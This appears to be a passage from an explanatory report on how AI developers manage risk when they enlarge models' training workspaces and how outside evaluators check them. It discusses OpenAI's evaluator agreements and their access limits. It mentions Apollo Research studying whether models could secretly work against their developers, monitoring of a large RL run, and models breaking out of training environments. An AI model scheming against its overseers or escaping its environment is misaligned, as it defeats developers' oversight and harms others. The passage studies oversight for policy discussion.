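People also disagree about who should bear the risk when a developer decides not to wait. In a post that thezvi quotes, Sean Heelan complains that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks a company should first guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses, and that if this makes good training difficult, that is the company's own problem. Thezvi is less strict and would accept limited expected damage if OpenAI paid for it, but not damage that could be unlimited.

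Heelan's standard is easier to meet when a company adds tokens in a sealed sandbox than when it adds a live connection. The company can almost guarantee that the extra tokens will harm nobody else, but it can't know in advance how much damage a live connection might do or whom it might affect. Thezvi's rule would therefore also be hard to apply to a live connection, because the company would have to show beforehand that the damage was limited.

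### Who can check

The companies that decide whether to enlarge a workspace also supply most of the evidence for that decision. Government institutes can test models before release, but OpenAI describes its agreements with the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as voluntary.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. None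 of these tasks, as ITPro describes them, is an independent attempt to break out of the training environment.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

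Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's Slack. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Her objection also applies to workspace changes, which are less visible than the launch of a new model. An engineer may raise a token limit or open a network route in an afternoon, and an assessor who can't read internal messages or talk freely to the engineers may never find out.
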